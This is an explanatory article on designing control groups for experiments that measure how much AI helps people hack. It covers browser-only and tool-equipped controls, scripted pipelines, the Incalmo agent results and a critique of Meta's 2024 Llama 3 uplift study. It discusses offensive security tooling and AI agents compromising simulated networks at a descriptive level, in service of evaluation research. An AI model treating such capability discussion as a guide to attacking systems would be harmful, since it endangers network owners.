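# Control groups in experiments on AI help for hacking: people, people with hacking tools, and automated tools

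## What is a cyber uplift experiment, and who is in its control arm?

A cyber uplift experiment measures how much better people attack computer systems with AI help than without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, on behalf of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body for advanced AI. The researchers gave 157 people hacking exercises, let half of them use AI tools, and compared the two halves.

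Cyber uplift experiments exist because benchmarks, the usual way of testing an AI model, score the model's answers and leave people out. A model can do well on a benchmark while the people who use the model get no further than they would have anyway. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has promised to track whether its models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats, and that Google has made a similar promise about help with serious cyberattacks. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI. Nobody can observe it directly, so an experimenter has to estimate it by observing other people, or the same people on another task, working without the AI.

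In terms borrowed from medical trials, people with AI access form the treatment arm, and people who do the same tasks without it form the control arm. Researchers assign participants at random so that, apart from chance, the arms differ only in AI access. Some researchers use each person as their own control. In one cohort of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants alternated between working with a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and working without one. Researchers may also sort participants into tiers by prior skill, as RAND did with novices and "technical" participants, because the same AI may help one group and not the other.

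Uplift is the difference in performance that AI access makes, measured against a stated comparator. The field has not agreed on this definition. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses "uplift" for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK institute reserves "uplift study" for studies of harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used "uplift" for improvements from one model version to the next. The word also implies an improvement. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find that AI access does not improve performance.

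### The exercises

Most experimenters use exercises instead of real targets. In a capture the flag challenge, or CTF, the organisers hide a string of characters where only a successful attacker can reach it, so producing the string proves that the attack worked. The university competition in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) had 17 such challenges in five categories, including cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

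A CTF challenge can be a single puzzle, but a real intrusion is an attack chain, a sequence of dependent steps from first contact with a system to the final objective. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a study of Meta's Llama 3 models, divided an attack on one practice machine into four checkpoints: finding out which services the machine was running, identifying a weak point, getting in, and gaining full administrator rights. One of the two simulated attacks in UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* is much longer, with 32 steps through a corporate network. Someone who can't complete one step can't attempt the next, so a single missing skill can end the attempt, and an aid that supplies only that skill can look very powerful.

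### A free toolkit that predates the chatbots

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the vulnerabilities they find. Much of the software these testers use comes in a penetration-testing distribution, an operating system with security tools already installed. The standard example is Kali Linux, which is free and open source and includes several hundred tools.

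Scanners such as Nmap probe a network and list its machines and the services they offer. Password testers such as John the Ripper check whether a password can be guessed by trying many possibilities. Exploit frameworks, of which Metasploit is the best known, provide prepared attacks on known flaws, so the user doesn't have to write one.

Kali Linux and its tools did not need a language model. Offensive Security released Kali in 2013 as the successor to BackTrack, according to DebianClub's *Kali Linux*. That was about nine years before ChatGPT. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites works from 2011 to 2014 for the tools themselves. An attacker who has never used an AI model can therefore download the whole kit for free.

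When an experiment gives people AI and hacking tools together, it is hard to tell which one helped. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a novice used a framework that connects language models to traditional penetration-testing tools, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had attempted a national cybersecurity challenge. These earlier competitors are a historical control, meaning that their past results take the place of a control arm run at the same time. If the novice does well, the comparison cannot show whether the language model, the tools, or the framework that made the tools accessible was responsible.

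Giving the control arm the same tools creates another problem. Kali's makers tailor it to experienced testers, and their documentation assumes prior knowledge. A novice given a working Kali machine in a laboratory has already received help, because at home they would have had to find the tools, install them and learn to recognise them as useful. A prepared machine may therefore overstate what a casual person would do without AI, while a bare browser probably understates what a determined person could do.

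### Four comparators

The people and software that an experimenter might set against AI fall roughly into four types.

| Comparator | What it has to work with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a browser | Search engines, documentation, videos, forums | Whether AI helps more than looking things up |
| A person with a standard toolkit | The same, plus a distribution such as Kali | Whether AI adds anything to the web and free hacking software |
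| A professional with their own tools | Training, experience, personal scripts and preferred software | Whether AI-assisted people, or AI alone, reach the standard of paid testers |
| A scripted pipeline | Scanners and exploit frameworks run in a fixed order, with no skilled judgement | Whether AI does more than automation that an unskilled attacker could already launch |

The second row is a tool-equipped control, which the definition of harmful uplift proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues seems to require. They want to measure the advantage that a determined user gains over openly available documents, search engines and "commodity software", and free hacking tools surely count as commodity software for an attacker. But when they describe the control condition in practice, they list web search, documentation and "other existing resources", so each experimenter has to decide whether that includes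 Metasploit.

The third comparator is hard to set up because professionals build up their own scripts and habits over years, and an experimenter who lets them bring everything loses control over what is being compared. IARPA (2025), the research agency of the US intelligence community, published documentation for a network-attack experiment in which participants could not load their own toolsets or earlier scripts and had to use the software on the test system. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave each of ten professionals a Kali machine. A standard setup makes the comparison between participants fairer, but it may also make professionals perform a little worse than they would on their own machines.

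The scripted pipeline stands in for an attacker with no skill, whom security people call a "script kiddie". According to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), such attackers could not exploit even known weaknesses without code prepared by more skilled programmers. With that code they could already do some damage. An experiment that uses only novices with a search engine as its comparator does not account for what the code can do unaided, and the measured uplift depends heavily on the choice of comparator.

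### "Unaided" usually means "with a search engine"

Almost everyone in a control arm can look things up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual arrangement for both weapons and cyber tasks, in which some participants have a language model and the internet and the others have only the internet. The biology trials from which cyber researchers borrow much of their method follow the same pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates earlier studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists a randomised exercise from 2024 that compared a language model plus the web with the web alone.

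*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives a full description of its control arm, called the "Internet arm". People in this arm could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked language models on both the study laptops and the network. Four of the 76 people in the arm still reported occasionally using AI as a study aid, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

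*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that control groups can be exposed to AI through search engine features and AI-written web pages. *LLM Novice Uplift* partly addressed this by sending its controls to Google's plain "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. A control arm "without AI" in 2026 is therefore somewhat artificial, because it reconstructs the internet as it was a few years ago. A regulator who asks what language models as a whole have added needs that baseline, but a company deciding whether to release one more model may care more about a comparison with people who already have last year's models.

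Cyber experiments raise the question of what software the control group had on its machines, which biology trials do not face in the same form. The answer is often hard to find. On RAND's summary page for its trial, Aguirre and colleagues describe control groups "without AI access" but do not list the tools those groups had. Wan and colleagues write in their main findings that they compared Llama 3 with search engines, which suggests that the control group had only a browser. But they explain in the appendix that all participants, including the control group, worked from an attack machine with hacking tools pre-installed.

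Secrecy accounts for some of the gaps. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies and found that published results often omit key details of method for safety reasons. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed. Security is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that the control group had Kali, which anyone can download. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a reporting template that requires the population, the AI condition, the effect size and the counterfactual. A cyber study that gives the counterfactual only as "no AI" leaves out what tools the control group had.

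### Three designs under one name

Researchers also use the word "uplift" for experiments that don't measure how much AI helps a person. Wan and colleagues tested Llama 3 on small vulnerable programs, with no human participants, and concluded that language models "still don't provide dramatic uplift". Researchers use the word for at least three designs, which differ in who or what does the hacking in each arm.

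The first design compares people who have AI with people who don't. RAND's trial and the volunteer part of Meta's study use it. This is the only one of the three designs that measures uplift to a person, because people do the task in both arms.

A second design compares an AI agent with people. An agent runs commands and acts on the results itself, while a chatbot only advises. Lin and colleagues put several agents and their ten professionals on the same university network of about 8,000 machines, and gave the agents the same Kali machine as the humans. Because both sides had the same tools, the comparison shows whether an agent can match a skilled tester. It doesn't measure how much a person would gain from having the agent, and that gain might be small for a professional who is already better than the agent.

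Sperisen and colleagues come closest to bridging the two. They reran RAND's exercises with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and compared it with the earlier human participants. Since the agent solved each exercise in under an hour on simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, they conclude that anyone able to install it could now do the same. The inference is reasonable, but testing it would require novices to use the agent themselves. In this study the researchers gave the prompts and stepped in when a process hung, and an untrained user might have given up during installation or failed to notice that anything had stalled.

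The third design has no people in it. The experimenter runs an AI agent and conventional security software against the same flaws and counts the successes of each. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a system of cooperating GPT-4 agents had some success on a set of web flaws, while Metasploit and the scanner ZAP both scored 0%. The earlier paper on one-day vulnerabilities (flaws already public but not yet patched everywhere) reported a similar failure by open-source scanners. It distinguished its work from the "human uplift" setting on the ground that agents, unlike people, are trivial to multiply. That is a fair reason why someone might care more about the third design than the first, but it also means that a large gap between agent and scanner does not show how much better people hack with AI.

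Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone as a third condition, alongside people with AI and people without it. If the AI alone does as well as the people who use it, the participants may have done little more than pass on its output, and in a two-arm trial that would look like human improvement.

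## How does the choice of comparator change the measured uplift?

The chance that someone solves a hacking challenge depends on their skill, the tools on their machine and whether they have AI, so we can write it as p(skill, tools, AI). A novice with only a browser succeeds with probability p(novice, no tools, no AI), and a novice with a hacking toolkit and a chatbot succeeds with probability p(novice, tools, AI). Experimenters estimate these probabilities by counting how many challenges people solve under each condition.

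Suppose an experimenter compares novices who have both AI and a toolkit with novices who have only a browser. The gain splits into two parts:

p(novice, tools, AI) − p(novice, no tools, no AI)

= [p(novice, tools, no AI) − p(novice, no tools, no AI)] + [p(novice, tools, AI) − p(novice, tools, no AI)]

The first bracket is the effect of the toolkit, which the novice could have had without any AI. The second is the effect of AI on someone who already has the toolkit. The term p(novice, tools, no AI) is added once and subtracted once, so the equation holds whatever its value.

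Comparing novices who have both AI and a hacking toolkit with novices who have neither measures only the combined gain from the two. If novices with the toolkit did equally well with and without the AI, the experiment would still show the gain from the toolkit, and calling that gain "AI uplift" would credit the AI with the effect of free software. Giving both arms the toolkit removes the toolkit's contribution from the measured difference.

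Random assignment can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else the treatment arm receives with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore asks researchers to keep conditions identical except for AI access, to justify their choice of control condition, and to avoid bundling AI with other changes such as a better interface or extra training. One suggestion is to give the control arm a placeholder interface with the same layout but the AI features switched off. In a cyber trial, the equivalent might be to give both arms the same prepared machine, with the AI removed for the control arm.

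The combined figure is still useful for some purposes. If a company sells a language model packaged with scanners and exploit tools, a regulator may want to know how much the whole package helps someone who had none of these before. But the figure doesn't show how much of the gain would disappear without the model.

### An example with forty invented challenges

The numbers in this example are invented. A novice with a browser, a toolkit and AI attempts 40 challenges and solves 14 (35%). The table compares this result with four others on the same challenges.

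| Comparator | Solved out of 40 | Solve rate | Difference from the AI-assisted novice's 35% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a browser | 2 | 5% | 30 points | 7 |
| Novice with a toolkit | 8 | 20% | 15 points | 1.75 |
| Scripted pipeline | 10 | 25% | 10 points | 1.4 |
| Professional with a toolkit | 28 | 70% | −35 points | 0.5 |

The AI-assisted novice's performance is the same in every row, but an experimenter could truthfully report either that AI multiplied the novice's success by seven or that the AI-assisted novice solved half as many challenges as a professional. The top two rows differ because the 30-point gain over the bare browser includes 15 points from the toolkit and 15 from adding AI to the toolkit.

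In the pipeline row, software with no skilled user beats a novice who has the same kind of software, which could easily happen. A novice may never open most of the tools, or may give up after the first error message, while a script runs everything in order. The script also contains some of its writer's skill, because the writer already decided which tools to run and when. The pipeline's 25% therefore reflects better tools as well as the absence of a person, so it doesn't fit neatly into a formula where tools are either present or absent.

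All of these rates also depend on which challenges the organisers chose. The pipeline might have solved most of a set of 40 machines with well-known unpatched flaws, leaving little for AI to add, but none of a set of 40 puzzles that need custom code. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that the design of a control arm without AI can have "many degrees of freedom", and the choice of tasks adds more of them.

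### Does AI help more when the tools are already there?

The table is missing one condition, a novice with AI but no toolkit. Suppose this novice solves 6 challenges, or 15%. The four novice results then form a two-by-two grid, which statisticians call a factorial design.

| | No AI | AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toolkit | 5% | 15% | 10 points, or 3 times |
| Toolkit | 20% | 35% | 15 points, or 1.75 times |

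AI adds 10 points without the toolkit and 15 with it. The 30-point gain over the bare browser is therefore 15 points from the toolkit alone, 10 from AI alone and 5 from their interaction, the gain that comes only from having both. The earlier decomposition added the toolkit first, which was an arbitrary choice. Adding AI first would have split the same 30 points into 10 for AI and 20 for the toolkit. AI's share depends on what the novice already has. Real attackers can download Kali for free, so 15 points is probably the better figure for them.

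Whether there is a positive interaction depends on how one measures it. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define interaction in points, ratios and odds, and warn that having no interaction on one of these scales implies an interaction on another. In points, the interaction in the invented example is 35 − 20 − 15 + 5 = 5, so tools and AI together add 5 points more than the sum of their separate gains. On the ratio scale, the interaction is the product of the "both" and "neither" rates divided by the product of the other two, or (35 × 5) / (20 × 15) = 0.58. A value below 1 means that the combination does worse than the separate ratios predict, which here is 3 × 4 = 12 times the novice's unaided success rate, or 60%. On the odds scale the figure is 0.64, also below 1. The toolkit therefore increases the uplift from AI when it is measured in points,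 but reduces it when it is measured in ratios or odds.

A 60% success rate can be the natural result when tools and AI are complements, meaning that each supplies something necessary that the other doesn't. Suppose that solving a challenge requires both suitable software and the knowledge to use it. A novice with a browser has a 25% chance of finding suitable software and an independent 20% chance of knowing how to use it, so the success rate is 5%. The toolkit always supplies the software, which raises the success rate to 20%. AI raises the chance of knowing how to use the software to 60%, so the success rate with AI is 15% without the toolkit and 60% with it.

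At the other extreme, AI and the toolkit do the same job. A chatbot might write a small password-guessing program, for example, but Kali already has several. If the toolkit also solved every challenge where AI helped the browser-only novice, the novice with both would stay at 20%, and AI would add nothing for anyone who had downloaded Kali. The invented 35% lies between these cases because some of AI's help is new and some replaces software already in the toolkit.

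AI can also replace knowledge of the tools. A novice with several hundred programs may not know which one to run, and a chatbot can tell them. This helps the novice, and it would count as uplift over a control group that has the tools but no AI. But an automated pipeline that runs every plausible tool in turn doesn't need the advice. If AI did nothing more than name the right tool, novices with AI would outperform novices with only the toolkit but do no better than the pipeline. Comparing AI with both controls would therefore be more informative than comparing it with only one.

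*Principles and Guidelines* estimates that measuring an interaction takes about four times as many participants as measuring a single effect, which may be one reason an experimenter would settle for two arms.

### Models score differently with different tools too

AI models also depend on their tools, as researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic found when they built a toolkit called Incalmo. The model chooses high-level tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out, rather than writing each command itself. Ordinary programs then carry out the tasks using tools like Nmap and stored exploits. Incalmo also keeps a record of the machines found so far, which the model can consult.

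In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests of six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partially compromised four others. Without it, no model completed an attack on any network, and only one, Claude Sonnet 3.5, copied out a single file.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, report a larger version with 40 networks. They ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Incalmo and with a plain command line, for which they wrote a prompt with an expert's help. The model succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 with the command line, a difference of 85 percentage points. Their definition of success is generous, since it requires taking only one important machine or file in any of five attempts. The difference remains large if success is required in all five attempts, which the model achieved on 28 networks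 with Incalmo and on none with the command line.

On a subset of ten networks, smaller models with Incalmo succeeded on nine, while larger models with the command line succeeded on two. Because the groups differed in both model size and tools, these scores alone don't show that the smaller models were better hackers.

The researchers also removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. When they took away the high-level tasks and left 19 simpler actions that did the same underlying work, none of ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks. The models still had the means to attack, but they had lost the grouping of small actions into sensible steps. That grouping is a form of expert knowledge supplied by the people who built the toolkit, much like the knowledge in the scripted pipeline.

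Singer and colleagues also ran Caldera, an open-source attack tool with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, and it made almost no progress on the ten networks. The model alone and Caldera alone mostly failed, while the model with the Incalmo toolkit mostly succeeded, which looks like strong complementarity between model and tools. This evidence is weaker than a full two-by-two comparison, though, because Caldera and Incalmo are different toolsets. A cleaner test would have run Incalmo's own programs from a fixed script, with no model choosing the steps.

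Newer models seem to need less help from the Incalmo toolkit. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic gave two of its models a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Claude Sonnet 3.5, with a command line and the standard Kali tools, searched its own machine, never scanned the target network and gave up. With Incalmo, it copied data from all 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts with only a command line and the Kali tools. It recognised a web application with a well-known flaw and wrote working code to exploit it, which Incalmo had done for the older model.

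Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress without Incalmo on five of the nine networks in that test, so the toolkit's effect depends on the network as well as the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the team built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, so the toolkit probably looks more useful here than it would on an unfamiliar network. Anthropic also acknowledges that the simulated networks had no active defenders.

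The vocabulary can also mislead anyone who compares these tests with human trials. A model "without the toolkit" still had Kali, which is what a human in a tool-equipped control arm has. In a human trial, "without tools" may mean having only a browser. If a model with Incalmo were compared with a person with Kali, the AI side would have specialised software that the human side lacks, even though both have "tools".

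### Two solve rates can hide an overlap

In the invented example, the scripted pipeline solves 10 challenges and the AI-assisted novice solves 14. If only eight of these are the same, the novice solves six challenges that the pipeline does not, even though their totals differ by four.

| | AI-assisted novice solves | AI-assisted novice fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pipeline solves** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
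| **Pipeline fails** | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| **Total** | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The AI-assisted novice solves six challenges that the pipeline can't and misses two that the pipeline solves, so the novice's total is four higher. An attacker who ran the pipeline first and then used AI would solve 16 of the 40 challenges.

With totals of 10 and 14, the number of new challenges could range from 4, if the novice solves everything the pipeline does, to 14, if they solve none of the same challenges. The solve rates would be 25% and 35% in every case. The number of new challenges matters to someone defending a network, because systems that only AI can break into are newly exposed. A system the pipeline can already break into was at risk before AI, and its owner could have found the problem by running the same free scanner.

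Singer and colleagues report results that allow a rough check of this kind. They counted the distinct machines or files that each system captured across its five attempts. Incalmo captured more than the plain command line on 37 networks and tied with it on the other three. The ties must be the three networks where Incalmo failed, because it captured nothing there, so the command line captured nothing there either. All three of the command line's successes were therefore on networks where Incalmo also succeeded. Here the difference in success rates equals the number of newly compromised networks, 34, but readers can only know that because the researchers reported more than the two rates.

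The check is harder with people because one novice may solve a challenge that another fails, while a script will usually solve the same challenges each time. Researchers would need a rule for when novices "can" solve a challenge, such as when at least half of them do, and the size of the overlap would depend on that rule. A lenient rule could include challenges that only one lucky participant solved, while a strict rule could exclude challenges that matter because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

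### Floors and ceilings

A control arm can also be so weak, or the exercise so hard, that almost nobody succeeds with or without AI, which researchers call a floor effect. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the participants with a language model (four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (five people). With 153 participants, even a doubling from five to ten would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

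Attack chains are especially prone to floor effects because each step depends on the one before. Suppose novices pass the three steps of a chain 50%, 20% and 2% of the time. Multiplying these gives a completion rate of 0.2%. If AI raises the pass rate on the middle step from 20% to 80%, the completion rate rises only to 0.8%. A trial with 100 people in each arm would most likely have no completions in the control arm and perhaps one in the treatment arm. Similarly, Aguirre and colleagues found that nearly all participants in the RAND trial failed the harder chains with or without AI.

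Giving both arms better tools can increase the measured uplift from AI, even though it removes the tools' own contribution. Suppose a toolkit raises the success rate of the last step of the invented chain from 2% to 40% in both arms. Completion of the whole chain is then 4% without AI and 16% with it. The AI is no better than before, but the measured uplift is 12 percentage points instead of 0.6, because attempts that reach the last step now succeed far more often.

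Challenges that are too easy create the opposite problem, a ceiling. If the control arm already solves 95% of them, AI can add at most 5 percentage points. Sperisen and colleagues, whose agent solved all the RAND exercises, suggest that capture the flag exercises may be approaching saturation. The RAND exercises were too hard to measure how much 2025 chatbots helped novices, but they can't distinguish between 2026 agents that solve all of them.

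*Principles and Guidelines* tells researchers to check for floor and ceiling effects in a pilot study. In a cyber trial, this means piloting the comparator as well as the treatment, because an exercise that is suitably hard for a novice with a browser may be far too easy for a professional.

### Points and ratios can rank studies differently

Suppose AI raises novices' success from 2% to 8% in one trial and technical users' success from 40% to 60% in another. Technical users benefit more on an absolute scale, gaining 20 percentage points to the novices' 6, but novices benefit more on a relative scale, because their success rate quadruples while that of technical users rises by half. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that this is a mathematical feature of the two scales. If AI and skill both affect success, the effect of AI must differ between skill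 groups on at least one scale.

The difference in percentage points shows how many extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts by each group, AI would add 60 successes among the novices and 200 among the technical users. The ratio shows how much an existing problem would grow, which may matter to a defender whose staff can handle the current number of intrusions but not four times as many. Neither measure includes the number of attackers, and there are probably many more novices than skilled ones.

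When the comparator is weak, one participant's result can change the ratio a lot. If the novice trial had 50 people in each arm, the control arm's 2% success rate would be a single person. Had one more control participant succeeded by luck, the ratio would have fallen from 4 to 2, and the difference from 6 points to 4. If nobody in the control arm had succeeded, the ratio would be undefined. The comparator also limits how large the ratio can be, since no one can solve more than all of the challenges. In the example with forty challenges, the ratio could reach 20 against a novice with a browser but only about 1.4 against a professional, so a "sevenfold" uplift over professionals would be impossible even if AI solved everything.

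## What did Meta's 2024 study find against people with a search engine?

Meta published an early uplift study of hacking in July 2024, when it released Llama 3 405B. Wan and colleagues had 62 Meta employees attempt one hacking challenge without the model and another with it, and found no statistically significant difference. The researchers list the target machines, the marking criteria and ten limitations, so an outsider can work out what the control condition was.

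Llama 3 405B is long out of date. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a later Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, which ran as an agent on ten practice machines. Given detailed hints, it completed a little over half of the intermediate steps but did not take full control of any machine. Stronger agents have followed, including the one that solved every RAND exercise in tests by Sperisen and colleagues. Meta's 2024 study tested a chatbot from that year, and it is now more useful as an example of how a comparator works.

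### Two challenges in one sitting

Meta advertised the study in internal interest groups, and 141 employees volunteered. Of these, 97 met the eligibility criteria, which included knowing how to use a Linux terminal, and 62 completed the study. The researchers classed 31 of them as experts and 31 as novices, based on self-reported experience. The experts had backgrounds such as professional penetration testing, hacking competitions modelled on real intrusions, or a practical hacking certificate. The novices were still technical staff who, unlike most members of the public, were comfortable with a command line.

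Each session was a two-and-a-half-hour video call. In the first hour, participants attacked a machine using a search engine but no language model. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour attacking a different machine, using the search engine and Llama 3 405B in a chat window. Meta used an unmoderated version of the model and did not tell participants which model it was. The model had no connection to the attack machine, so participants copied text back and forth.

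The two targets, Wifinetic and Antique, came from Hack The Box, a commercial site where people practise hacking. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to attack Wifinetic first and the other half to start with Antique, so any difference in difficulty between the machines would affect both hours about equally.

The researchers measured progress by the four checkpoints, or phases, described earlier. Participants timed themselves and reported when they had passed each one. The study lead then read the terminal transcripts, corrected the times and removed any phase that did not meet the criteria.

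### The control condition was more than a search engine

Meta's general report on the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes the baseline as "access to the open internet" and does not mention the hacking tools that every participant had in both hours. Participants worked from a Pwnbox, Hack The Box's online attack machine, and staff on the video call introduced the available tools.

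The researchers do not list those tools or give the version of the machine, but Hack The Box's own documentation gives some details. In *Introduction to Pwnbox*, Gordon describes the machine as a customised version of Parrot Security, a penetration-testing distribution similar to Kali, and mentions that Metasploit is on its taskbar. *Hackers love Pwnbox and its Parrot OS tools. Here’s why!* (Hack The Box, 2021) lists Metasploit, Nmap and the network analyser Wireshark, plus about 600 more tools, scripts and applications. Hack The Box updates the machine every month, so its exact contents in 2024 are uncertain, but it very probably included the core tools. Participants connected through a text terminal, which may have made programs with graphical windows harder to use.

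The marking criteria also required tools. To pass the first phase, a participant had to find the relevant services with a network scanner, and anyone who reached a service some other way got no credit. Someone with only a browser would have had to install a scanner to pass. The first hour was therefore effectively a control with hacking tools, though it was not labelled that way.

The researchers also do not say whether they blocked published solutions to the target machines in the control condition, or whether search results could include AI-written summaries. They withheld the machines' names, which would have made solutions harder to look up. Access to either solutions or summaries would have helped people in the first hour and made the model look less useful in the second.

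### Seven more phases among 31 novices

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with the model, compared with without | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase, among people who completed the same phase in both hours | 9 min 12 s faster | 1 min 44 s faster |
| p-value for the difference in phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two hours did not really differ. For novices it was about one in three, above the usual threshold of one in twenty for statistical significance. No novice completed all four phases in either hour.

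The 22% gain looks smaller in absolute terms. The 31 novices could have completed at most 124 phases in an hour, four each. They completed 32 (26%) in the hour without the model and 39 (31%) in the hour with it, or about one phase per person each time.

The novices' gain of seven phases is also very uncertain. If we treat the 124 possible phases as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 fewer phases in the second hour to 21 more, which would be a two-thirds increase. This is only a rough guide, because each person attempted several phases in order, so the phases aren't really independent. Novices would have needed to complete about 46 phases in the second hour, instead of 39, for the difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

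Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects and that the sample was smaller than they wanted, because they had limited numbers of volunteers, supervisors and Hack The Box accounts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports of uplift experiments state what the experiment has enough statistical power to detect. Without this, readers can easily mistake a failure to detect a difference for evidence that there was none. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* makes that mistake more likely by summarising the results as "insignificant uplift", since in ordinary English "insignificant" means small.

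The time savings also need careful interpretation because the average includes only people who completed the same phase in both hours, leaving out anyone who got stuck in either one. Wan and colleagues add that novices seemed to save time mainly on phases that would not have taken them much longer without the model.

Participants' opinions of the model were more favourable than their scores, so a study that only asked novices whether AI helped would have reported a clear benefit. Of the 31 novices, 22 said that the model had reduced the mental effort required, which was the only statistically significant survey result. Experts were less positive, and one said that the model was "as bad as I am" at these machines. The correlations between time saved and how helpful people found the model were all below 0.2, so opinions were a poor guide to performance.

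### Everyone worked without the model first

The study's main weakness is that all 62 people worked for an hour without the model and then an hour with it, so any change between the two hours gets counted as an effect of AI. Randomising the order of the target machines doesn't solve this, because it only balances the machines' difficulty.

By the second hour, people had practised connecting to the attack machine, knew what the phases looked like, and had just scanned a target, which they could do again. The break was short, so all this was still fresh. This would make the model look more helpful than it was. But people may also have been tired after an hour of hacking, and some had meetings scheduled after the session, so they may have felt more time pressure in the second hour if the session overran. Tiredness and time pressure would make the model look less helpful.

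Novices completed about 0.23 more phases per person in the second hour, when they had the model. That difference is the sum of the model's effect and the net effect of being in the second hour, which includes practice and fatigue. If practice outweighed fatigue by 0.23 phases per person, the model had no effect. If fatigue outweighed practice by 0.2, the model added 0.43 phases per person, nearly twice the measured difference.

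D may also have differed between the groups. A novice can learn a lot in an hour of hacking, while an expert learns little from an easy machine but still gets tired. Practice and fatigue alone could therefore explain why Meta saw novices improve and experts get slightly worse. The model may also have helped novices more than experts. Wan and colleagues accept that their design can't show which explanation is right, and write in the appendix that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or bias.

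The usual remedy is a crossover design, in which half of the participants get the treatment first and the other half get it second. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, explain that this spreads the effects of learning and exhaustion evenly over the treatments. For people who work without AI first, the difference between their two scores is U + D, as in Meta's study. For people who have AI first, the difference is U − D, because practice or fatigue then affects the hour without AI. The average of these two differences is U.

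This calculation assumes that nothing from the hour with AI carries over into the hour without it. But someone who learns a useful command from a chatbot will remember it. If that adds C to their score without AI, the difference for the AI-first group becomes U − D − C and the average becomes U − C/2, so a crossover would make the AI look less useful than it is. Drug trials deal with this by waiting for the drug to leave the body between treatments, but Frattini and colleagues point out that software researchers would need people to unlearn what they had learned. Only about 3% of the 67 crossover experiments in their review included carryover in the analysis.

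*Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024) shows the same trade-off in another field. People drew software diagrams with a chatbot and with an ordinary drawing tool. The researchers used a crossover design because practice improves performance in the second session, but acknowledged that tiredness and carryover could still affect the results.

Meta ran the control hour first, which avoided one kind of carryover because nobody could take lessons from the model into that hour. The design also gave two results per person. Separate groups would have split the 31 novices into arms of 15 and 16, making the comparison even less precise unless Meta had found more volunteers.

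Guidelines for crossover experiments recommend a statistical model with separate terms for the treatment, the period and the order of treatments. But no model can separate the effect of AI from the effect of the second hour in Meta's data, because participants all had AI in the second hour and none had it in the first.

Balancing the tasks across conditions doesn't balance the order of the conditions. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing vulnerable code, each participant solves two tasks by hand and two with a language model, and every task appears in both conditions across the group. Meta balanced its tasks in the same way by swapping Wifinetic and Antique. With four tasks per person, though, an experimenter could also have participants alternate between working with and without AI, which is impossible when each person does only one task with AI and one without.

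Meta used a stronger design in the same round of testing when it studied whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical or biological attacks. It assigned separate teams to work with and without the model, and ran a preliminary study to check that the sample was large enough. RAND also used separate control groups in its later cyber trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that researchers sometimes apply the word "uplift" to before-and-after comparisons, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whether a study can establish cause.

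### Other flaws, and which way they push

| Feature of the study | Likely effect on measured uplift | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Observers watched the sessions | Lower | One participant let the model finish long answers, for the observers' benefit, instead of interrupting it |
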